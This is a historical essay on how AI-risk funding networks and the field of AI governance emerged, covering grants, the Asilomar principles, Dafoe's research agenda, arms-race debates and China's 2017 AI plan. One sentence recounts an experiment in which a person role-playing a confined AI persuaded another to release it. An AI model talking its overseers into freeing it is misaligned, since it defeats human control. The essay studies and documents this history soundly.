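The philosopher Price, the astronomer Rees and Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the Oxford institute's administrator, became the centre's founding executive director, and Sandberg calls the institute and the centre siblings. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Price directed the new centre from Cambridge, with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley.

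The other groups were smaller and less attached to universities. Baum and Barrett's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treated AI as one of many dangers, including nuclear war. Baum later wrote a paper on the long-term future of civilisation with Sandberg, Armstrong and Hanson. The Foundational Research Institute published Tomasik's essay on international cooperation and the AI arms race. Its founders wanted above all to prevent suffering, including suffering that a victorious AI project might cause, so they had a reason to study conflict between AI developers even if that conflict did not threaten human extinction.

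AI Impacts gathered evidence about the pace of AI progress and asked experts for their forecasts. Ough traces the project to work Grace did with colleagues at the Oxford institute, but MIRI hosted it in its early years, and Grace's study of Szilard was also MIRI work. Because a small number of people moved among a few employers, it is often unclear which organisation deserves credit for a piece of work.

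### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought together AI researchers, company staff and writers on AI risk in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Around the same time, it published an open letter, signed by many prominent computer scientists, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's reviewers attended the meeting and wrote that mainstream computer scientists had previously paid the risks limited attention. But they could not tell how many signatories thought people might lose control of an advanced AI, because the letter also covered much less controversial subjects.

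Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to distribute, which Ough calls the first major funding for work on AI safety. The institute's call for proposals covered technical topics, such as how to prove that a program has certain properties, as well as law, ethics, economics and education. It also invited bids for centres on AI policy. Applicants could study whether policies should apply to one organisation, one country or the whole world, and whether inspectors should monitor software, hardware, projects or individuals. Shulman and Armstrong had raised the same problems about arms control.

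In July 2015, the same month as its letter on autonomous weapons, the institute announced 37 grants totaling about $7 million. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge that would develop policies for governments and companies. The Oxford institute's share was $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received smaller grants.

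Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, dates the strategic centre to 2015, while Sandberg dates it to 2016. The dates probably differ because work began some time after the grant was awarded. Creighton also describes Oxford's Governance of AI Program as the main research programme that grew out of the centre. If so, the field that Dafoe named in 2018 can be traced to that grant, although Bostrom, who received it, had already been writing about the subject for more than a decade.

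### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held another large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California. Participants worked on a list of principles for AI, and the organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. Two are about races. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth, "AI Arms Race", reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

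The fifth principle is close to what Armstrong and colleagues had recommended in 2013, and uses their word for the competitors, "teams". It calls for developers to cooperate but doesn't specify how to check whether they do, or what happens if they don't. The eighteenth is mainly a matter for governments, but it covers only one kind of weapon. Neither deals with two states racing to build general AI, which Shulman and Armstrong had feared most. The last of the 23 principles comes nearest, since it calls for superintelligence to benefit all humanity and not one state or organisation. Bostrom had proposed much the same thing in *Superintelligence*.

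Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were among the signatories. Their signatures show that by 2017 leading developers accepted the argument about haste, at least in general terms. The signatures are weaker evidence that anyone was willing to slow down, because the principles did not require signatories to give anything up.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was sceptical at first. It began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute and explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. MIRI (2016) lists three more public exchanges with Karnofsky and colleagues in 2013 and 2014, and says such conversations helped it refine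 its arguments.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals attracted more good applications than Musk's money would cover. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a grant of $1,186,000 for additional projects, made partly to support the first formal call of its kind in the field. Open Philanthropy reported that it had since raised the priority of AI risk. An outside report on donors, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, partly credits the institute with winning Karnofsky over.

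In 2016 Karnofsky announced on behalf of Open Philanthropy, then closely tied to GiveWell, that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He based the case on three tests the funder applied to every cause.

The first was importance. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. People might misuse such a technology, or it might cause a catastrophic accident. Karnofsky did not think an accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make up for that.

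The cause also had to be neglected, and few organisations worked on the risks. Their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, leaving no other private donor of similar size. Karnofsky particularly wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to different scenarios.

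The greatest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early. Karnofsky had come to think that some technical problems were ready for study and philanthropy was good at supporting a young field for decades. Publicity about the risks could also do harm by leading to crude media coverage and then to bad regulation.

Racing comes up only briefly in this argument, as one reason institutions might take too few precautions. So the funder most responsible for the growth of AI governance was persuaded mainly by the size of the danger, and competition was one of several reasons it wanted policy research.

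### The grants of 2016 to 2018

Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Good Ventures reported that this was despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. A year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

The Future of Humanity Institute received £1,620,452 in March 2017. Of this, £1 million was to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, so that it could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about its next academic grant. The rest was for junior staff. The institute also announced £88,922 for a specialist in biological risks.

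Bostrom was a major reason for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Its investigator, Nick Beckstead, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions. But Beckstead worried about relying on one person, because Bostrom's own work already had funding and Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance. He also noted that the institute had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy. It was then the leading centre for work on how governments should handle AI, and it had philosophers and some machine-learning researchers but few people who had studied government.

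A far larger award followed in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the total as up to £13,428,434 over three years, with each year's share about four and a half times the institute's previous yearly budget. The award was for work on AI, biological risks and the long-term future in general. The largest parts were for a training programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for hiring and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The award page does not give a separate figure for AI governance.

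The Future of Humanity Institute could not spend all of the £13.3 million donation announced for it. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the donation the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, but only £6 million was committed up front, and much of the rest depended on hiring. Sandberg says a large part remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments and later stopped them altogether.

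### How far the network overlapped

Several of the founders had known one another long before this money arrived. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Sandberg and Yudkowsky were also members, as was Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who later worked at Oxford. In a 2005 experiment, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded Carl Shulman to let it out. Shulman later became a research fellow at MIRI and, as MIRI's *New Paper* records, contributed to the Oxford race model while working there.

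People also moved from the research groups to the funder. Dewey, one of the Oxford institute's first AI safety researchers, was running Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk by 2017 (Dewey, 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*). Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed MIRI, was a research analyst at GiveWell by 2015. Beckstead, who investigated both of the large grants to Oxford, had written a report in 2014 with Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom, the institute's director. Open Philanthropy published its reservations about the institute despite these ties, though the institute's staff reviewed both grant pages before publication.

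The main sums on record show a similar pattern.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's Oxford school | Future of Humanity Institute | £2.5 million, 2006 to 2014 |
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | $1.6 million in all |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | $1.6 million by April 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute, mostly with Musk's money | Future of Humanity Institute researchers | $1.8 million, 2015 |
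| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre | £10 million, from 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million, 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million, 2016; $3.75 million, 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | £1.6 million, 2017; up to £13.4 million, 2018 |

Tallinn connects more of these groups than anyone else. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him as one of its largest donors and a co-founder of both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Others in these groups gave MIRI smaller amounts, including $26,010 from Tomasik and $33,104 from Victoria Krakovna, another founder of the Future of Life Institute.

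These ties affect how much weight the early writings deserve as evidence. MIRI, the Oxford institute and Tomasik all warned about races, but they did not reach that conclusion independently. They read one another's work, and Shulman helped write much of it. Sociologists have since criticised the network for being closed. The ties do not make the argument wrong, and they are common in new fields, where few people are qualified to judge a proposal and most of them know the applicant.

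The network was also less self-contained than the list of friendships suggests, because Martin, Amlin and the European Research Council all had their own reasons for funding it. The Council gave the Oxford institute €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty. The largest single sum before 2018 came from the Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity that a soap manufacturer endowed in the 1920s.

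## How AI governance became a named research subject

Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that the Future of Humanity Institute had little experience of policy analysis. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, helped to fill that gap. He studied war between great powers and leaders' concern for reputation and honour. He had been interested in AI since his student days but planned to leave it until he had tenure. He used to tell friends that there was still time because computers could not beat the best players at the board game Go. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016, Dafoe decided he could not wait and contacted Bostrom. He described this decision to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers.

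When Wiblin asked why others had become interested at about the same time, Dafoe named AlphaGo and *Superintelligence*. He thought work on the politics of AI was about two years behind technical AI safety because AI researchers noticed the danger before social scientists did. Creighton traces the Oxford programme to a research centre that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, but Dafoe did not mention funding in his answer.

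### From a Yale group to an independent centre

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists as its predecessors the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which began at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. The name changed gradually in 2018, and Dafoe's research agenda from that August uses both names, with the centre's on the title page and the programme's in the first footnote.

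The group was small. In the interview with Wiblin, Dafoe said it had almost a dozen people. GovAI (2019) reported a core team of seven researchers, with 16 affiliates and collaborators. The group's funders included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

People in these circles had usually called their subject "AI strategy", and in the interview Dafoe treated "AI governance" and "AI politics" as other names for it. In January 2018 he gave a talk at Stanford University that divided the subject into three parts. The abstract, *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe, 2018), used "AI governance" both for the whole problem and for the third part, the global institutions people should work towards. By August he had renamed the third part "AI ideal governance", so "AI governance" referred only to the field. The name "AI governance" probably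 made the subject easier to place in a university, because people there already taught and studied governance, while "strategy" can sound like a plan for one side to win.

### What the agenda set out to study

Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. He used "advanced" to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, so the definition leaves out most of what governments were regulating at the time.

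Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory concludes, a year from now, that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. These might include hacking, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or how to release it. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what the laboratory, governments and the public should do. His scenario starts inside a company or research group, unlike the government project that Shulman and Armstrong had imagined in 2011.

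Dafoe cited a survey of AI researchers to show that this was worth preparing for. The median estimate was about a 10 per cent chance of AI better than people at every task within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. He warned that people who build AI are not experts at forecasting it.

He also defined *transformative AI* more broadly than Karnofsky had, to include any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He admitted that the broader term might distract researchers from the largest effects. But it let them learn from people studying smaller effects, and a technology's importance can be hard to see early on, as few people who saw the first steam engines would have thought them revolutionary.

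Dafoe compared the three parts of the field to parts of building a city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI may be able to do, how soon, and how much effort it takes to make it safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might come into conflict, and corresponds to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan.

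The technical part affects the others because it determines how much warning people would get. One of Dafoe's examples is *overhang*, a stock of a resource that a discovery suddenly makes useful. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Dafoe told Wiblin that whoever trained the first human-level system might be able to run 10 million copies on the same computers. If so, a laboratory could go from having no human-level systems to running millions almost at once, and rivals and regulators would have little time to respond.

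In the political part, Dafoe warned against assuming that governments control the public mood. American intelligence agencies knew about the Soviet satellite programme before Sputnik flew in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the satellite did not matter much, but within months public alarm had changed US technology policy. Dafoe asked what a similar moment for AI would look like, and thought AlphaGo had come closest, mainly in East Asian countries where people hold Go in high regard.

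He called ideal governance the least developed part of both the agenda and the field's work. People in the field had thought much more about what to avoid than about what they would build if everyone cooperated.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI might lead to catastrophe, and competition plays a different part in each.

| Catastrophe | How AI might bring it about | Part played by competition |
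|---|---|---|
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons shift power from the public to its rulers | Small: a ruler without foreign rivals could use the same tools |
| War between great powers | A shift in power tempts a state to attack first, or a crisis moves too fast for people to manage | Rivalry between states is the cause |
| AI with the wrong aims | A superhuman system pursues aims that people do not share | Developers in a hurry take fewer precautions |
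| Erosion of values | Everyone keeps giving up what they care about in order to keep up | The competition does the damage |

The last three fit the argument about rivals, but the first does not. Authoritarian governments have often fallen because soldiers would not fire on crowds, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would not need the soldiers' consent. An agreement to end an AI race would do little to reduce that risk.

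Dafoe thought that preventing a disaster might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. Such powers would also be useful to a tyrant. He described this as a conflict between security and autonomy, and proposed familiar protections such as elections, independent courts and the division of power. He did not claim to know whether these would restrain a body with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

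### Races and ways out of them

The pages on race dynamics are mostly questions. The 2013 formal model implied that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. Dafoe called this plausible and important but asked whether it held in general, and cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

Dafoe reasoned that if close races are the dangerous ones, AI leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. This reasoning supports secrecy and perhaps export controls. But researchers at the centre soon questioned export controls. In a 2019 article, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe argued from history that such controls are a poor tool for technologies with both civilian and military uses, unless governments apply them carefully.

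Dafoe suggested that countries are more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

- they expect to gain a great deal from an agreement;
- they already trust one another;
- they agree on what compliance would mean;
- they can check it quickly and publicly;
- a country that cheated could not gain a decisive lead before the others noticed;
- they have little other reason to cheat.

He thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four. It did better on trust, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. That advantage was shaky even in 2018. Elsewhere in the agenda he mentioned American and European fears that China was extracting technology from Western firms, which he said had arguably motivated President Trump's trade war.

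The remaining condition, a large gain from agreement, would be met if governments came to believe that an unrestricted race threatened human survival. The most promising way to secure a treaty was therefore to persuade governments of the existential risk, but AI researchers themselves disagreed about it.

Dafoe described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before. A safety agency would set standards, an option he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also judge whether countries met the standards and authorise others to punish those that did not. A third kind could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would itself develop AI and have a monopoly on it, as the planners of 1946 had wanted for atomic materials.

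Dafoe also asked whether one side could end a race by assembling a winning coalition, or by "stabilising" the world on its own. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a singleton that one group creates by winning. The agenda therefore left open whether to end a race by treaty or by victory, although Dafoe clearly preferred cooperation.

Dafoe also worried that talk of an arms race could help start one. In 2017 news organisations around the world reported Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe pointed out that Putin was chatting to Russian students about their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But if a government thinks its rival believes in the race, it has to prepare for what the rival may do, even if it doesn't believe in the race. Dafoe preferred to quote Hassabis, who had warned at Asilomar of a "harmful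 race to the finish" without naming an enemy.

### What came from international relations

*Syllabus* (Zwetsloot, 2018), a reading list on AI and international security, is the clearest record of what the group borrowed. Zwetsloot compiled it after running a two-week research course at Yale in May 2018. The theoretical readings, almost none of which mention AI, cover bargaining, verification, signalling, deterrence, the balance between attack and defence, and international institutions.

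One theory treats war as a problem of commitment, which helps to explain why Dafoe listed preventive war among his four dangers. Suppose that two countries are equally strong, but AI will soon make one much stronger. The rising country would like to promise not to abuse its new strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. The other country may therefore decide to fight while it still has a chance. This can happen even if neither side is reckless or misinformed.

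The group also tried to extend such theories. Security scholars often ask whether a technology favours the attacker or the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the answer changes as both sides invest more. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helped attackers at first and defenders later.

In a hypothetical program with ten flaws, an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws it finds and the defender misses, on average 10 × p × (1 − p). That is 0.9 flaws when p is 0.1 and 2.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.9 again when p is 0.9, because the defender has then repaired nearly all of them. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore make software less secure for a while and more secure afterwards.

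The field's other main source was existential-risk writing, which supplied the concern with superintelligence, the idea that a system might have the wrong aims, and the habit of choosing problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Dafoe credited Dewey, of Open Philanthropy, with the wording of the four dangers, and also thanked Bostrom, Shulman, Yudkowsky, Grace, Tallinn and Karnofsky. He thanked people from outside that network too, such as the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Kenneth Schultz and the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig.

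The combination was awkward for some political scientists. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe said that political science doctoral students did not find his concerns crazy, though one joked about no longer having to quit smoking. At Yale, someone asked how he would do empirical research on events that had not happened. He conceded that it was hard to get data on the future, and told Wiblin that social scientists should let the question determine the method. That is reasonable advice, but researchers who follow it still need a way to find out whether they are wrong.

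### Policy for a world with superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a colleague at Oxford, had already tried to say what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming. They called their method a "vector field approach", because they wanted to show the direction in which policy should move whatever someone's starting values. Dafoe's agenda lists eleven of their aims:

- quick progress, AI safety, a readiness to stabilise the world if necessary, and an orderly transition;
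- benefits for everyone, generosity, and continuity with existing arrangements;
- reasoning from first principles, wisdom, speed with decisiveness, and adaptability.

Several items on the list conflict. Quick progress leaves less time for safety, and a government that can act fast and decisively may have fewer people to tell it when it is wrong. The list is more useful for noticing what a proposal neglects than for choosing between two proposals.

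The paper's most practical use was in thinking about wealth. Dafoe's agenda draws on it for the idea that people might agree now to share gains that they would refuse to share later, because they care less about distant money, would get little extra benefit from the last part of an enormous fortune, and do not yet know who will have it. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of such a fortune and promises to give away half, it gives up only 5 per cent of the fortune on average. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the centre turned this idea into the *windfall clause*, under which AI companies would promise to give away much of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy. The clause would also make losing less painful, and the 2013 race model suggests that this would make competitors more careful.

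### Finding people to do the work

The subject had no degree courses and few possible supervisors, so its founders advertised for recruits. The first numbered interview in the 80,000 Hours podcast series was *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute while finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. Wiblin introduced the subject with questions about who would decide when a superhuman system was safe to release, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race.

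Brundage also wrote a careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours had just published. In a later edited version, he listed nine organisations as a nearly complete set of places to study long-term AI policy. Three of them (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI) were building AI themselves. He advised newcomers to read roughly three AI papers a week until they could hold a casual conversation with AI researchers. He also warned that newcomers could do harm. Telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, might make an arms race more likely.

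Dafoe recruited through talks. In Boston he asked for people with almost every kind of skill, including administration and media work. In slides for machine-learning researchers, also titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, he suggested that they help outsiders understand AI, build contacts with scientists abroad and choose technical problems relevant to social ones.

He advised students who wanted an academic career to describe their work in terms that political scientists already used, such as the control of technologies with both civilian and military uses. He had found that professors at Oxford and Yale were sympathetic when students did this well. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) came out of his Yale seminar on the global politics of AI and appeared in the student journal's issue for the university's Acheson Prize.

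A harder problem was deciding what recruits should do. Flynn spoke of "disentangling" research, which means working out what the questions are when they are poorly defined. Few people had shown they could do this, and Dafoe thought it was hard to do on a large scale. By the time of his interview, however, he believed there were enough well-defined projects for ordinary researchers, including historical case studies, models of competitive races, forecasts and studies of public opinion.

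The centre's first summer fellowship, in 2019, had more than 250 applicants for five places, though much of the advertising had gone to followers of *effective altruism*, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that already took existential risk seriously. That year Jade Leung completed the centre's first doctoral thesis, on how control of aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had passed between groups as each technology matured.

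Recruits soon left universities. Brundage joined OpenAI, Zwetsloot joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and others went to RAND, Anthropic and governments. Dafoe became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*. A few dozen people could therefore make the argument about AI races from inside the organisations it concerned, whatever influence their publications had.

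### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Brundage and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the best-known joint project of these years, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared in February 2018, after a workshop at Oxford. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

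*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over roughly the next five years, including hacking, personalised fraud, attacks with drones and other machines, and the use of surveillance and propaganda against the public. None of these threats requires superintelligence or a race between states, which made it easier for people with different views of AI's long-term future to work together. The report's proposals included closer cooperation between researchers and policymakers, and experiments with less open publication where a result might be easy to misuse.

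The last proposal challenged AI researchers' strong habit of publishing everything. Computer-security experts often favour revealing a flaw, because the owner of the software can then repair it. In a later paper for the centre, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing AI research would not necessarily bring the same benefit. For instance, if a published method makes it easier to imitate someone's voice, a software company cannot make listeners better at detecting the imitation.

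### Why extreme risks came first

Dafoe gave three reasons for writing more about risks than opportunities: people often have to anticipate risks earlier, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind losses more than they value gains. He chose extreme risks over moderate ones because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists, including many effective altruists, who gave priority to extreme stakes. He said this focus did not necessarily mean that extreme outcomes were likely or that extreme risks were the most important.

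This explains the choice but doesn't give anyone else a reason to make it. Dafoe had given one in Boston, starting with war. Small wars are much more common than world wars, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths. If the same pattern holds for even larger wars, most of the expected harm comes from wars of a kind that has never happened, those that kill a billion people or more. He then counted future generations. A billion people living sustainably for a billion years would make about 10,000 trillion lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion would be worth as much as saving a thousand lives.

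Dafoe told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously. The arithmetic makes almost any work on preventing extinction look worthwhile if it reduces the risk even slightly, and he acknowledged that nobody could easily tell whether an effect that small was real. The arithmetic also assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones.

In his interview with Wiblin, he made an argument that needs neither assumption, so even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could accept it. He said that even if AI stopped improving, existing methods with more data and sensors could cause mass unemployment, turn free trade into a contest between national champions, and help dictators repress their citizens. They might also reveal the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack.

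The agenda offers much less to people whom AI was already harming. Dafoe's slides for machine-learning researchers list fairness in hiring, lending and policing among the near-term problems of governance, but the agenda mostly uses such cases to illustrate later problems. For example, after Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company removed the label. Dafoe mentioned this as the kind of patch that would not work for more general systems. A civil-rights lawyer would have been more interested in who was liable and how those affected could complain.

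### Law and responsible innovation

Many lawyers and social scientists had come to AI through such questions. Brundage estimated in the careers guide that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. Since 2012, legal scholars had been meeting at the We Robot conferences to discuss liability, accountability and military robots. Calo (2017), a law professor, wrote a long article on AI policy that covers privacy, access to data, taxation, the displacement of workers and the expertise governments need. Calo thanked Brundage for his help, so the two groups were at least in contact.

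Brundage's 2019 dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, started from responsible innovation, an approach that scholars had developed for other new technologies. It requires innovators to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, include the people affected and change course in response. Brundage judged existing work on AI governance by these four standards. He found that attempts at anticipation were underdeveloped, and that AI researchers reflected too little on their assumptions, involved too narrow a range of people and had changed very little in response to ethical concerns.

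He tested three remedies. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler ran a workshop in which participants sketched different futures for AI, and found that people had been treating separate questions as one. He surveyed experts and found that they disagreed about values as well as forecasts. He also built models, using one to examine whether an "AI arms race" was a prisoner's dilemma or the more hopeful trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a later paper, he, Askell and Hadfield developed that idea into proposals for cooperation between companies.

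Responsible innovation changes who takes part in the debate about AI races. Dafoe asked which institutions could prevent a disaster and how to get powerful groups to accept them. Brundage warned that, unless more people had a say, the tools for anticipating AI might entrench those already in power. Zwetsloot acknowledged that the readings in the syllabus were heavily skewed towards a Western perspective. A reading list on competition with China that mostly leaves out Chinese views makes it harder to judge how China would respond to a proposal.

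The extreme-risk researchers later widened their subject. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse was not enough, because AI can also change a situation so that competent, well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous decisions. In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe called for a broad field. GovAI still concentrates on security threats from general-purpose AI, but it also supports work on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable companies because it sees the solutions to many of these problems as intertwined.

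## Government plans, military AI and counts of the competitors

While Dafoe was recruiting researchers at Yale and Oxford, defence officials, diplomats and campaigners were separately debating AI weapons that engineers could already build or would soon be able to build, so they didn't need to believe in superintelligence to take part. The two groups began to share people and vocabulary around 2017.

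### Weapons that choose their own targets

In 2009 the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The founders thought lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight, endangered civilians in war and threatened peace between countries. The committee joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts unusually cruel or indiscriminate arms. Shulman's paper on intelligence explosions, also published in 2009, dealt with a different danger, a state pulling far ahead in research.

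In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, known for its concern about superintelligence, published an open letter for AI researchers to sign. The signatories called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and predicted that an arms race would be almost inevitable if any major military power went ahead with developing them. Diplomats already understood this issue. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, the Oxford researcher Ding (2018) counted 3,462 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories. Only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

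In a 2016 position paper at the UN, China questioned whether existing international law could deal with fully autonomous weapons, the first permanent member of the Security Council to do so. But governments have never agreed on a definition of these weapons, and the convention works by consensus. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments decided on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not settled whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. People who want a treaty on general AI can take some comfort from the decision, though it came slowly and covers only one class of weapon.

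In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on AI and other new technology to preserve America's military lead. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to identify people and objects in drone video. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who started it, was concerned about China's military use of AI.

### The Chinese plan of July 2017

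On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, appeared within two weeks.

The State Council did describe a competition. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", wrote that developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". It set targets for three dates:

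| Year | China's intended position | AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the "primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

Ding cites an estimate that the AI industry was worth about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the first target required it to grow tenfold in three years. The 2030 target was about $150 billion.

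The targets in the table are for output and technical standing. None resembles the outcome that Bostrom, and Shulman and Armstrong, had imagined, in which the winner has power over every rival. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

Military AI is one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted universities, companies and the defence industry to share their advances, and AI to support command decisions and military equipment. It also expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable, partly by detecting changes in the public mood. That passage is more relevant to Dafoe's fear of lasting totalitarian rule than to a race between countries.

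Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council foresaw risks of lost jobs, invasions of privacy and problems in international relations. It wanted China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025, and promised to take part in the global governance of AI and to study common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". CNAS (2019) points out that the plan does not address arms races, although it promises more international cooperation on rules.

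### How English-language accounts went further

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, described a Chinese plan to "capture the lead" in AI by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* called it an opening salvo in a "global race to dominate AI". According to the European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions*, the plan aimed to make China "the dominant global player". The Chinese government's account was milder. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology.

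The plan aims to achieve world-leading technology and occupy the "commanding heights" of AI, so "lead" is a fair description of its goal. "Dominate" overstates it, because a country can be the main centre of innovation in a field while others remain strong in it, as the United States has been in software.

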